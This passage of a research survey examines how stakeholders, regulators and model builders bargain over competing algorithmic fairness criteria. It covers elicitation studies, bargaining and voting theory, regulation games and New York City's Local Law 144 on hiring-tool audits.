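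These choices produced 128 pairs of features and metrics. Counterfactual fairness appeared in 31 of them and demographic parity in none. In 28 pairs, participants defined their own metric, mostly by combining existing ones. Twenty of the 26 participants used different metrics for different features. For example, one used consistency for credit history, equal opportunity for foreign workers and conditional parity for gender. Ten participants changed their ranking at the end, before anyone tried to persuade them, so their priorities were not entirely fixed.

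Their thresholds were strict, mostly below 6%. On average, they permitted a gap of 3.2 percentage points in error rates between foreign workers and others. A test set of 200 people is too small to check such a limit. If a model approves 70% of people and the test set contains 100 from each of two groups, chance alone will often produce a gap of five points or more. A regulator who adopted this threshold would need far more data, or would fail many models that treat the groups equally.

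The researchers left out four participants because they judged fairness by which features the model should use to assess someone's ability to repay, rather than by its results. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, made room for this view. They asked 18 people to describe fairness in their own words and then turn the description into criteria that a computer could check. The participants wrote 47 criteria:

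| Type of criterion | Number |
|---|---|
| An existing metric | 15 |
| A combination of existing metrics | 8 |
| A new metric for the model's results | 6 |
| A new rule about the model's procedure | 18 |

Ten of the 18 procedural rules banned features, such as gender or a telephone number, from the model's training. The others controlled how much influence features could have. One participant required the model to use credit history and savings, give credit history the most weight, and give gender and age none. A bank can meet such a rule and still have very unequal approval rates, so a negotiation that covers only the usual criteria leaves out much of what these people wanted.

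Eight participants wrote criteria about both procedure and results. These can conflict in the same way as the teams' settlements, because a model that must ignore gender can't use it to correct a gap between men and women. One participant combined counterfactual fairness with demographic parity for gender, which causes the same problem. The software let people join metrics with "and" or "or", give them weights, or make one a fallback for another. All eight combinations used "and", the strictest option. People were more flexible about whole lists of criteria, since several said a model could pass by meeting only some of them or only the most important ones.

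### Opposed roles in a hiring game

The credit studies involved only people who might apply for a loan. FairPlay, a hiring game by Behzad and colleagues, comes closer to a dispute between opposed parties. Four groups of five people played it, each person taking a different role, such as manager or union representative. The first three groups played with assigned preferences, some of which conflicted. For example, the manager favoured white men over 42 from elite colleges, while the union representative cared equally about both sexes, all races and all ages. The fourth group had work experience relevant to the roles and chose their own preferences.

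The players looked at a diagram of how features such as gender and work experience affected hiring in a synthetic dataset of 4,000 candidates. They took turns to strengthen or weaken these links, and the software showed how each change affected the candidates they cared about. The game ended when all five players accepted the result at the end of a round. The groups agreed after five, two, three and three rounds, which took 60 to 90 minutes.

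In three of the four games, players accepted a final result in which applicants with little work experience did badly, although at least one player had wanted to help them. But the players don't seem to have argued hard for their roles' interests. All four groups left age, race and gender with very little influence, despite the manager's assigned preferences. Behzad and colleagues report that many players weakened these links on principle and paid little attention to their own scores. A real manager with the same preferences might have refused to weaken them.

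The agreements also lowered the model's accuracy at predicting hiring decisions, from 76% when trained on the original data to 69% in one group and 63% in the other three. The code published with the study compares the predictions with the altered hiring decisions, so the fall means that hiring had become more random, not necessarily that the model chose worse programmers. An employer would still want to know about the fall before accepting an agreement. The accuracy figures were hidden from the players to avoid overwhelming them, so their agreement doesn't show that they would have accepted this loss.

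### What these agreements are evidence of

All seven groups in the two negotiation studies reached agreement. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the number of groups matters more than the number of people. Even if the seven groups were a random sample of similar negotiations, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 35%, at 95% confidence. Most volunteers also came through universities, and the participants in the first three hiring games were all students or employees recruited through a computer science department.

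Few of the people in these studies had anything at stake in the system they were judging. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019) reports an experiment with COMPAS data whose subjects were not affected by COMPAS. For that reason, it warns against using their answers to change the tool and suggests asking inmates instead. The credit studies recruited people who might one day apply for a loan, but no loan depended on their answers.

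In *I think this is fair*, Luo and colleagues deliberately removed self-interest by not telling participants how the model would rate them, because earlier research had found that people consider a system fairer when it favours them. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) describes an experiment that tested this effect by telling some online workers that an algorithm had passed them for a qualification. Hiding the result makes sense for a study of people's principles, but it removes the self-interest that a study of bargaining needs. In the 2026 study of the 47 criteria, 13 of the 18 participants considered what might happen to other people, while five, including an immigrant whom a lender had once rejected, drew on their own disadvantages.

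Participants also had no material reason to misstate their preferences. Those in the EARN Fairness study received a £20 voucher whose value didn't depend on what their team chose. Team 2's members probably deadlocked because they were convinced they were right, rather than as a bargaining tactic, since they had nothing to gain by holding out. These studies show that people want different things and will often compromise, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a vendor would exaggerate its demands to get a better deal.

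The negotiations also had no realistic disagreement point. In FairPlay, disagreement led to another round. In the EARN study, the researchers were ready to suggest a Borda vote if a team needed one. No group in either study could choose to have no algorithm, so the Participation Council in Amsterdam, which wanted none, could not have expressed its position.

### What a test of strategic behaviour would need

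An experiment could pay people in ways that give them opposed interests. One player, the lender, might earn money for every loan repaid, while others represent applicants from two groups with different base rates of repayment and earn money for every approval. The players would negotiate a rule for approving loans, and an existing rule would stay in force if they failed to agree. Each player would know only their own payments, but the researchers would know everyone's, so they could tell when a player made false claims about what they needed.

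Some false claims might be mistakes, so the researchers would also need to vary the negotiating conditions. They could replace unanimity with a vote, or the existing rule with a ban on lending, while leaving the payments for each agreement unchanged. If a player then made different claims about the same rules, it would probably be because they expected the others to respond differently. The experiment would need dozens of groups and should show the players how much each rule reduces accuracy.

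No published study appears to combine real stakes with opposed roles. *Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical* (Peng, Naecker and colleagues, 2020) proposed an experiment in which online workers would vote on how to distribute bonus payments. The vote would be hypothetical for half of them and would decide the actual payments for the other half. Comparing the two groups would show whether people want the same rule when their own money depends on it. But all the voters would be workers, and they would not negotiate.

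Paid roles are also limited, because an experimenter can pay someone to want more approvals but not to believe that an algorithm violates their rights. Real negotiations, such as one between a city and its welfare clients, would include such beliefs and have real consequences, but researchers wouldn't know what each side would accept. They could ask the parties in confidence before the talks and compare the answers with the parties' public demands, provided the parties trusted them enough to answer honestly.

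## Models of stakeholders bargaining over a criterion

The volunteers in the negotiation studies had little to gain by holding out and little to lose if talks failed. A mathematical model can include both incentives, but only by assuming them. In a small illustrative model based on the court example, P (perhaps a group of defence lawyers) wants error-rate balance, and V (perhaps the vendor) wants predictive parity. P's payoff is 0.30 minus the gap between groups A and B in false positive rate, and V's is 0.30 minus the gap in positive predictive value. The 0.30 sets each party's worst payoff at zero.

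| | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in predictive values | P's payoff | V's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Rule 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Rule 3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

Each party can accept Rule 1 or insist on its own criterion. If only P insists, V gives way and the court adopts Rule 2. If only V insists, the court adopts Rule 3. If both insist, the talks deadlock, and each gets a payoff *d*. The table shows P's payoff first in each cell:

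| | V accepts Rule 1 | V insists |
|---|---|---|
| **P accepts Rule 1** | 0.20, 0.17 | 0, 0.30 |
| **P insists** | 0.30, 0 | *d*, *d* |

### The cost of deadlock

Suppose deadlock is worth 0.05 to each party, perhaps because the court would then buy another tool that neither likes much. If V accepts Rule 1, P gets 0.30 by insisting and 0.20 by accepting. If V insists, P gets 0.05 by insisting and 0 by accepting. Insisting is therefore P's dominant choice, meaning the better one whatever V does, and the same is true for V. Both insist and get 0.05, although both would have preferred Rule 1, a situation known as a prisoner's dilemma.

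Now suppose deadlock costs each party 0.05, perhaps in legal fees. A party facing an opponent who insists now does better to yield, since zero is better than −0.05. In two of the game's equilibria, one side always insists and the other always yields. The payoffs don't determine which side yields, so each has a reason to look unwilling to. For example, V might promise predictive parity in contracts with other courts. In a third equilibrium, both sides choose at random, with P insisting 73% of the time and V 67%, so the talks deadlock almost half the time.

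A small change in *d* thus produces a different game. To predict the result, an analyst has to know whether each party prefers deadlock to giving way, and parties have good reason to hide this.

Deadlock may also benefit one side more than the other. If Rule 3 is already in force and remains so when talks fail, V gets 0.30 by insisting, whatever P does, and has no reason to concede. Northpointe was in roughly this position, since COMPAS came close to predictive parity and remained in use whether or not its critics agreed. If Rule 1 is in force instead, both parties insist and the talks fail, but the court keeps the same rule it would have had if both had compromised.

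Parties that expect to meet again can escape the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each accepts Rule 1 as long as the other does, but insists in every later negotiation once the other has betrayed it. With deadlock worth 0.05, P gains by cooperating if each negotiation has at least a 40% chance of being followed by another. V needs a chance of at least 53%, because it gains more from a single betrayal. A vendor and a national defence organisation might expect to meet that often, but the defendants in one county probably would not.

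The conflict in this game also depends on the requirement that the tool catch 80% of reoffenders, which neither P nor V cares about. Without it, they could agree to flag only 50 people in A and 80 in B, all with a score of 0.80. The false positive rate would be 2% in both groups, a flag would be right 80% of the time in both, and each party would get the full 0.30. But the tool would miss 596 of the 700 reoffenders, including 92% of those in A and 68% of those in B, so it would not meet P's criterion, which covers both kinds of error. A more realistic game would need a player who cares about missed reoffenders, and a payoff for P that counts both error rates.

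### Two ways to choose a fair bargain

If the parties can make a binding agreement, a mediator might ask which agreement would be reasonable. The mathematician John Nash proposed an answer in 1950. As Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) restate it in *Fairness-Aware Meta-Learning via Nash Bargaining*, the solution is the option with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point. For P and V, with payoffs *u* and disagreement payoffs *d*, the product is

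(*u*_P − *d*_P) × (*u*_V − *d*_V).

If both parties get zero when they fail to agree, the product of their gains is 0.20 × 0.17, or about 0.03, under Rule 1 and zero under Rules 2 and 3, so Nash's solution is Rule 1. A coin toss between Rules 2 and 3 gives each party 0.15 on average, for a product of about 0.02. Rule 1 also has a higher product than any partial version of either repair, such as raising B's false positive rate to 15% instead of 20%.

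Nash derived the product from four axioms, or conditions that a good solution should meet:

- *Pareto optimality.* The chosen option is Pareto-efficient.
- *Symmetry.* If the parties are in identical positions, they get identical payoffs.
- *Invariance.* Measuring one party's payoff on a different scale doesn't change the choice.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* Removing an option that the solution didn't choose doesn't change the choice.

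If the parties can use lotteries between options, the product is the only solution that meets all four.

Invariance is useful here because P counts points of false positive rate and V counts points of predictive value, and nobody knows how to convert one into the other. A mediator who added up the payoffs would choose Rule 1 if the points count equally, but Rule 3 if each of V's points counts for more than 1.5 of P's. The Nash product selects Rule 1 either way. *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* (2026) gives a similar example in which two users share one unit of electric charge. When the users are alike, every method gives each of them half. When the first user's costs are multiplied by three, the method that helps whoever is worst off gives that user most of the charge, while Nash's solution still gives each user half. This is an advantage if the factor of three is only a change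 of units, but if the first user really does suffer three times as much, the equal split does not reflect that.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected to the fourth axiom in 1975. They replaced it with *individual monotonicity*, which says that new options must not leave a party worse off if they don't improve the best result available to the other party. Nash's solution can violate this. Theirs gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain:

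(*u*_P − *d*_P) / (best *u*_P − *d*_P) = (*u*_V − *d*_V) / (best *u*_V − *d*_V).

Each party's best payoff is 0.30, so Rule 1 gives P 67% of its possible gain and V 56%. If the court can carry out part of the repair in Rule 3, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves slightly towards V and gives each party about 60%. This solution wrongly flags about 109 people in A instead of 100 and catches no more reoffenders, so its only benefit is that the two parties make equal concessions.

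### When the parties cannot split the difference

Some disputes have no middle option. Suppose the law requires the tool to meet one of the two criteria exactly, which rules out Rule 1. Rules 2 and 3 each give one party 0.30 and the other nothing. If lotteries are allowed, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both a coin toss between these two rules.

Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, argues that a rational arbitrator cannot rank a coin toss between two rules above both of them. According to the standard theory of choice under risk, a lottery is worth the average value of its possible results, which can't exceed the value of the best one. Peitler turns this into an axiom, *no benefit of randomization*, under which an option that is best when lotteries are forbidden must still be among the best when they are allowed.

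Together with five other axioms, this leads to the *relative utilitarian* solution, which rescales each party's payoffs so that disagreement is worth 0 and its best option 1, then chooses the option with the largest total. Rules 2 and 3 both total 1, so the arbitrator may choose either one or toss a coin. If Rule 1 is available, it is chosen, with a total of 0.67 + 0.56 ≈ 1.22.

The methods can select different rules when the only available compromise is poor. Suppose the only alternative to Rules 2 and 3 is a rule that gives each party 0.10, and lotteries are forbidden. Nash's solution selects this compromise because its product is above zero. Peitler's solution selects a rule that lets one side win outright, because the compromise has a relative utilitarian total of only 0.67. Peitler notes that the American Arbitration Association, which settles commercial disputes, says its arbitrators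 decide clearly for one party in over 94.5% of cases.

Peitler accepts that people may value a public coin toss because it gives everyone a chance, but leaves this out of the theory by treating the toss as secret. This simplification is harder to defend when the theory is applied to a court, because defendants may care a great deal about how the court chose the rule it applies to them.

Peitler also designed a procedure for an arbitrator who doesn't know the parties' payoffs. Each party proposes an option and states how good it is for each party on the scale from 0 to 1. If the proposals are identical, the arbitrator adopts the option. If they differ, the arbitrator puts the one with the higher stated total to a vote, and its opponents vote first. Anyone who rejects it gets a lottery ticket for their own favourite option, with a chance of winning equal to the value stated for them in the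 proposal.

If P and V both propose Rule 1 with honest values, neither gains by deviating. P could propose Rule 2 instead, but to beat the total of 1.22, P would have to claim that Rule 2 is worth more than 0.22 to V. Rule 2 is worth nothing to V, so V would reject it and take the ticket. P would then get nothing, whether V won Rule 3 or the talks failed. The procedure's weakness is that the parties must know each other's payoffs, although the arbitrator need not.

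### Voting over the rules

Committees usually vote, and voting requires only rankings, not payoffs. According to *Bridging Machine Learning and Mechanism Design towards Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), most work that combines people's views of fairness uses some form of majority rule. With three stakeholders and three options, majority preferences can be inconsistent. Suppose the court wants the fewest errors, and there are 320 under Rule 1, 400 under Rule 2 and 420 under Rule 3. The vendor again wants predictive parity. A regulator wants the tool to meet one of the two disputed criteria, preferably error-rate balance, so it ranks Rule 1 last.

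| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
| Vendor | Rule 3 | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
| Regulator | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 1 |

The court and the vendor prefer Rule 1 to Rule 2. The court and the regulator prefer Rule 2 to Rule 3. The vendor and the regulator prefer Rule 3 to Rule 1. So for every rule, a majority prefers some other rule. If the committee votes on two rules and then puts the winner against the third, the rule that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of votes chooses the result.

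The cycle depends on the regulator's dislike of the middle option. If P replaced the regulator and ranked Rule 2 first, Rule 1 second and Rule 3 last, Rule 1 would beat both of the others. Parties who disagree about how far to go in one direction or the other can usually vote without creating a cycle, but a party that rejects halfway measures can cause one.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other methods based on rankings can't escape such problems entirely. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible combination of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet these three conditions:

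- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how the individuals order those two.
- No individual's ranking always becomes the group's ranking.

Majority voting on pairs meets all three conditions but, as the cycle shows, doesn't always give a consistent ranking. The Borda method always does, but it fails the second condition. With 2 points for a first choice and 1 for a second, the three rules tie at 3 points each. If the vendor moves Rule 1 above Rule 3, Rule 1 gets 4 points and Rule 2 still has 3. The group now ranks Rule 1 above Rule 2, although nobody has changed their mind about those two.

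Arrow's impossibility theorem covers only methods that use rankings alone, so it doesn't apply to Nash's product, which uses the size of each party's gain. Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, go further than the theorem allows when they infer from it that no form of debate can guarantee a fair outcome. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) draws the more modest lesson that designers should ask which desirable properties a method preserves, rather than look for a single best method.

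The vendor's change of ranking could also be a tactic. Suppose the committee breaks ties in favour of Rule 2. Honest votes then produce Rule 2, the vendor's last choice. By pretending to prefer Rule 1 to Rule 3, the vendor gets Rule 1, its second choice, and neither of the others can get a better result by changing their vote. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if three or more options can win, any method that picks one winner without using chance either lets a single voter dictate the result or sometimes lets a voter gain by lying.

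The theorem does not show how often lying helps the liar. The vendor had to know how the others would vote, and a wrong guess could have left it worse off. In *Fair Agents*, Forster, Müllner and colleagues (2026) describe a framework that would make such guesses harder by hiding each party's preferences from the others. It gives users, businesses and third parties separate software agents and combines the agents' recommendations by vote. The framework is still a proposal, and they note that nobody has systematically compared voting methods for this purpose.

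### Demographic groups as players

In several published models, the players are the groups that the criteria compare. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, treat the training of a single model for several groups as a bargain between those groups. Each group wants the lowest possible prediction error for its own members. The disagreement point is a crude prediction, such as the average for everyone, and a group's best result is the error of a model trained to suit it alone. A group's relative improvement is

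(error of the crude prediction − error of the shared model) / (error of the crude prediction − error of the group's best model).

Han and colleagues choose the model that makes the smallest of these fractions as large as possible. For two groups, they prove that this is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which is the only solution with Pareto optimality, symmetry, invariance and individual monotonicity. No solution has all four properties with three or more groups, so they use a weaker form of monotonicity and, when models tie, compare the second-worst group, then the third-worst. No group does worse than under the crude prediction if that prediction is one of the available models.

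They tested the method on 2018 US census data, predicting the income of full-time workers in all 50 states. They divided workers by sex or by race and used one feature at a time (age, education, marital status or householder status), which gave 400 cases. The two groups stood to gain about equally from a better model in only 27% of these cases. In North Dakota, age could reduce the prediction error for non-white workers about ten times as much as for white workers. An established method, which minimises the largest shortfall from any group's best model, gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement but made predictions for white workers worse than the crude average. The bargaining solution gave both groups 57% of their possible improvement.

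This is a useful way to share accuracy between groups, but the groups in the model don't disagree about what fairness means. They all want accuracy, whereas real defendants who will reoffend may not. The fractions can also be equal while false positive rates and predictive values differ. Han and colleagues remark that fairness metrics or other measures could replace groups in their method, which would turn it into the bargain between P and V, but their experiments don't include such a case.

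Zeng and colleagues have groups bargain at each step of a model's training. Each group values a proposed change by how much it reduces that group's error, and the disagreement point is no change. They introduced bargaining because ordinary methods kept making changes that went against some group's interest. Bargaining improved performance by up to 10% and reduced disparities by up to 67%. But the groups bargain only in the first stage of training. In the second, the developer pursues a fairness goal that the groups did not help choose.

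The disagreement point can be modeled precisely. In *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021), a system learns which option works best by trying options on people from different groups. A group's disagreement point is the best it could do if the groups shared no information. A group that learns little from the others can demand more because it would lose little without an agreement.

### Stakeholders as players

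*First-See-Then-Design* models three parties: a decision-maker who wants profit, the people being judged, and a social planner who wants fairness between groups. The planner's payoff depends on a theory of justice. An egalitarian planner wants to minimize the difference between the groups' average well-being, while a planner who follows the philosopher John Rawls wants the worst-off group to do as well as possible.

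The choice of theory matters even in the court example. If being flagged lowers a person's well-being by one unit, Rule 1 lowers average well-being by 0.50 in group A and 0.24 in group B, while Rule 2 lowers it by 0.50 and 0.32. An egalitarian planner prefers Rule 2 because it narrows the gap, even though it makes B worse off and A no better off. A Rawlsian planner is indifferent because A, the worse-off group, fares the same under both rules. In experiments on German credit data, a lender with separate policies for each group could satisfy the Rawlsian planner and keep about 98% of the largest possible profit. Complete equality left less than 75%. Adding some randomness to the lending decisions gave the egalitarian planner a better result for the same profit.

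The method shows the stakeholders the range of efficient policies and leaves the choice to them, so it does not model how they would bargain over it. Only one of the three parties has a view about fairness between groups.

Systems that recommend loans or films come closer to representing several views of fairness. In *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation*, Aird, Štefancová and colleagues (2024) gave software agents different fairness metrics and combined their rankings with those of an ordinary recommender. In a test on microlending data, one agent's goal was to place loans above $5,000 near the top of people's lists. Another's was to give prominent places to loans from countries that attract few lenders, and a third's was to draw 20% of recommendations from neglected sectors.

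The Borda method preserved accuracy fairly well but improved fairness least. The best method added a fixed bonus to the scores of the loans that an agent favoured. It raised a combined fairness score above 0.9 out of 1, with no noticeable loss of accuracy. But the agents' goals were different, not incompatible, since a large loan to a neglected sector in a neglected country serves all three. Aird and colleagues chose the metrics without consulting the stakeholders, and the agents never misreport their preferences.

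*From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Forster, Autischer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar but untested system for matching people to jobs, with agents for the candidate, the company and the regulator. The regulator's agent would handle fairness between groups, which again leaves little room for a dispute over criteria.

Chaki and colleagues used language models instead of fixed rules. Two models debated for three rounds over how to divide hospital beds, drugs and nursing time among eight patients. One followed an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, and the other had either no special instructions or instructions to favour certain demographic groups. The joint result sometimes met fairness criteria that neither model's own proposal had met, and the first model partly corrected the second's bias. This is evidence about correcting a biased negotiator, whereas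 in a dispute between P and V both sides have a defensible criterion.

### Players with rival criteria

Heller's teaching page *Algorithmic Fairness as a Multi-Stakeholder Game* (2026) presents the problem as a game between a platform, a disadvantaged group and a regulator. Heller says that some people will demand demographic parity and others calibration, but in the model the platform wants accuracy, the group wants demographic parity, and the regulator wants a weighted mixture of the two. No player wants calibration or error-rate balance. The players also have no moves, and Heller works out which threshold each would prefer and which thresholds are Pareto-efficient, but not what the players would do.

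Heller also misstates the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues by listing demographic parity among its three conditions. If it were one of them, perfect prediction would no longer be an exception to the theorem.

Rahman and colleagues come closer to a model with rival criteria. In a case study with COMPAS data, they assign a different metric to each of three stakeholders, though they call these assignments hypothetical. Public safety advocates want people who reoffend to get similar treatment if their records are similar. Civil rights organisations want equal results across groups, and social workers want equal results among people who reoffend.

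Rahman and colleagues trained the model that each stakeholder would choose alone, allowing accuracy to fall by at most five percentage points. These models scored 0.83, 0.95 and 0.96 on the stakeholders' own metrics, where 1 is perfect, and were 93% to 96% accurate. COMPAS was right about only 65% of the Black and white defendants in ProPublica's data, so Rahman and colleagues' data probably contained information that revealed the outcome. The trade-offs they report may therefore not apply to a real risk tool. They reached a compromise by adjusting the weights on the metrics. No stakeholder can refuse a compromise, exaggerate or walk out, and none asks for predictive parity.

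There appears to be no established model in which the players hold rival fairness criteria and choose their moves strategically, though the tools for building one exist. For example, *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Xu and Luo, 2026) uses the Nash product to score compromises between parties with different goals, such as a regulator and a company planning drone routes. The method lets each party state how far it will move from its own best result, and it works even when no option is best for everyone. To apply it to a court, someone would have to find out how much a defence lawyer or a vendor minds each additional point of disparity, and what each would get if the talks failed.

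## Models of regulators and system builders

Meeting the agreed fairness criterion often makes a system less accurate, so a regulator has to make compliance worthwhile for the builder. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Yaghini, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a game between a company that builds a model and two regulators, one for fairness and one for privacy.

### Three players and their losses

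The fairness regulator picks a metric and announces γ, the largest violation it will tolerate. In most experiments, the metric is the demographic parity gap. The privacy regulator announces ε, the "privacy budget" used in differential privacy. This standard limits how much any one person's data can change the results of training. A lower ε means stronger protection, and each extra unit loosens the guarantee by a factor of about 2.7.

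The builder then releases a model. The regulators measure its actual violation, γ̂, and estimate the budget it actually used, ε̂. Each player wants the smallest possible loss:

- fairness regulator's loss = max(0, γ̂ − γ)
- privacy regulator's loss = max(0, ε̂ − ε)
- builder's loss = model's error + λ_fair × fairness fine + λ_priv × privacy fine

A regulator's loss is therefore zero while the model stays within the regulator's limit, and proportional to any excess. The regulator fines the builder this loss multiplied by a rate, *C*, that the regulator chooses. The λs, which only the builder knows, convert fines into units of error and so measure how heavily the builder weighs fines against error. In each later round, the regulators adjust their fines and the builder retrains the model.

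Yaghini and colleagues first simulated regulators that announced limits but no fines. In all four of these games, the early models met both limits, but the builder then improved its own results until it broke one of the limits.

### How large the fine should be

Suppose a regulator tells the builder of the court tool to keep the gap in false positive rates within 2 percentage points, while the court insists on catching 80% of reoffenders in both groups. Rule 1 misclassifies about 16% of defendants and has a gap of 10 points, 8 over the limit. With the scores assumed earlier, the builder can narrow the gap only by wrongly flagging more people in group B. Narrowing it by one point raises the overall error rate by 0.4 percentage points, so complying raises it by 3.2 points.

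If the builder minds the fine for each excess point as much as 0.3 points of error, the total fine is equivalent to only 2.4 points of error, so the builder keeps Rule 1 and pays. If it minds the fine for each excess point as much as 0.5 points of error, the total is equivalent to 4.0 points, so it complies and avoids the fine.

Yaghini and colleagues warn that very large fines may drive builders away. In their equations, however, no fine is too large, because a builder that complies never pays it and builders have no option to leave. The warning makes sense if a builder can't be sure of passing, for example because the regulator measures the gap on a small sample. Yaghini and colleagues suggest a fine equal to the builder's gain from the violation.

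A regulator that doesn't know the λs can find such a fine by trial and error. In one simulation with face photographs, both regulators started with a rate of 1, and many of the builders exceeded the fairness limit by about 6 points. Tripling both rates ended this, but stricter enforcement of the fairness limit pushed the builders towards larger privacy violations, and the privacy regulator had to raise its rate again, to 4.5.

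### A shared frontier and the first move

The equilibria described so far are Nash equilibria, which can be very hard to compute and may leave every player worse off than necessary. Yaghini and colleagues look instead for *correlated* equilibria, in which all players see a common signal, such as a traffic light, and nobody gains by ignoring it.

In the regulation game, the signal is the Pareto frontier, the set of models that cannot be improved in accuracy, fairness or privacy without getting worse in another of the three. The players estimate the frontier in advance by training many models. They then take turns moving along it, which rules out results that every player would want to change. Each regulator adjusts its own limit, the builder adjusts both limits, and a new model is trained after every round to check the estimate. The paper proves that this procedure reaches a correlated equilibrium.

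The regulators need to know roughly where the frontier lies, but they don't need the builder's data. When Yaghini and colleagues gave the two sides different sets of face photographs, the builder's model was about 2% more accurate than the regulators', but the violations followed a similar path. But face photographs are easy to get, whereas a city that regulates hiring software may have no comparable records of job applicants and may not be able to inspect the software.

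The order of moves also affects the results. In a gender-classification task, the privacy budget was on average 4.0 lower when the regulators moved first than when the builder did, which tightens the privacy guarantee by a factor of about 55. The disparity between groups fell by only 0.02, and the model was 5 percentage points less accurate and answered 5 percentage points fewer of the queries it received. Yaghini and colleagues caution that results from one task may not carry over to another.

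### Two regulators with rival criteria

This game models the trade-off between fairness, on one side, and privacy and accuracy, on the other. It has only one fairness regulator, which uses a single metric, so no two fairness criteria conflict. They would conflict if a second fairness regulator with an incompatible metric replaced the privacy regulator.

Suppose one regulator fines the builder of the court tool for any gap in false positive rates, and another fines it for any gap in predictive values. If the tool must still flag 80% of reoffenders in both groups, no model can avoid both fines. Rule 1 has gaps of 10 and 13 points, for a total of 23, while Rules 2 and 3 each have a single gap of 30 points. If both regulators charge the same rate per point, the builder pays least by keeping Rule 1 however high the rate is, so doubling both fines would double what the builder pays without changing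 anything for defendants.

The first regulator has to charge more than about 1.7 times the second's rate to move the builder to Rule 2. The second has to charge more than 1.25 times the first's rate to move the builder at all towards Rule 3. Each regulator can therefore get its way only by charging more than the other, and neither's loss function includes the resulting cost to the builder.

As in the game between P and V, the conflict depends on the required detection rate. Without that requirement, the builder can avoid both fines by flagging no one. The regulators could prevent this by tolerating gaps of 10 and 14 points, which Rule 1 would meet. But they would have to agree on those limits, which is a bargaining problem.

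### Games that are only a way of calculating

Some training methods also have a player called the regulator or auditor, but no real party plays the game. In the general method that Kearns (2021) describes in *Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, the developer wants the rule with the fewest errors among those that satisfy certain fairness constraints. To find it, the developer's program sets up a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The learner proposes a rule, the auditor penalises any violations of the constraints, and the learner tries again. Under suitable conditions, the game converges to an equilibrium that gives the developer the desired rule.

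The learner and the auditor are parts of one program. No one bears the auditor's penalties, and the learner can't hide data or leave the market. Kearns mentions that stakeholders could supply the constraints, for example by saying which pairs of people should get the same outcome. But the constraints are fixed before the game starts, so the stakeholders would take no part in it.

The method can check many overlapping subgroups, such as disabled Hispanic women over 55 with low incomes. Such a subgroup may do badly under a rule that treats women overall the same as men and Hispanic people overall the same as non-Hispanic people. A builder that wants to comply with a regulator could use the method to do so. Models like that of Yaghini and colleagues can be used to study whether the builder wants to comply. Yaghini and colleagues point out that a game with several regulators and a builder doesn't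 reduce to a two-player zero-sum game.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 makes it possible to compare these models with the conduct of real companies. Under the law, which took effect in July 2023, employers may not use certain automated tools to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested the tools within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

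The law's rules prescribe one measure, the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group.

This is demographic parity expressed as a ratio. In the city's sample audit, a tool selects 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.84. Calculating the ratio requires no data on job performance, so auditors avoid the dispute over error rates and predictive values.

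If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss a large disparity. Half of the men and half of the women may score above the median, giving a perfect ratio of 1, while everyone in the top 5% is a man. An employer that interviews only the top 5% would then interview no women.

The published ratio also leaves out anyone whose sex or race is unknown, which is 250 people in the sample audit. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool had rejected, the ratio would fall from 0.84 to below 0.80, the threshold of the 80% rule. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that missing data could often hide ratios below 0.80 in real audits too.

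In the regulation game's terms, the city chose a metric but no γ, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.30 has complied. Fines apply only to using a tool without the audit, the published summary or the notice. They are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. The law binds employers, who usually rent their tools, but not the vendors who build them.

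Few employers have published audits or notices. For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Their search and a follow-up survey found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other parts of the job market. By November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500.

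### When employers decide whether the law applies

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Of two employers using the same software, the law covers one that gives the score slightly more weight than the interview but not one that weights them equally. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and 23 of the 26 that answered Wright and colleagues' survey said it did not.

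The regulation game of Yaghini and colleagues assumes that regulators examine every model, but the city may not know that a tool exists, so an employer can choose to publish nothing. An employer without an audit on its website may have no tool, a tool outside the law, an unfinished audit or a bad result that it would rather not publish. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider can confirm compliance but not its absence. Job seekers can infer very little from an employer's silence under the present law. If everyone knew which employers the law covered, job seekers could treat silence as a bad sign, and employers with good results would have a reason to publish them.

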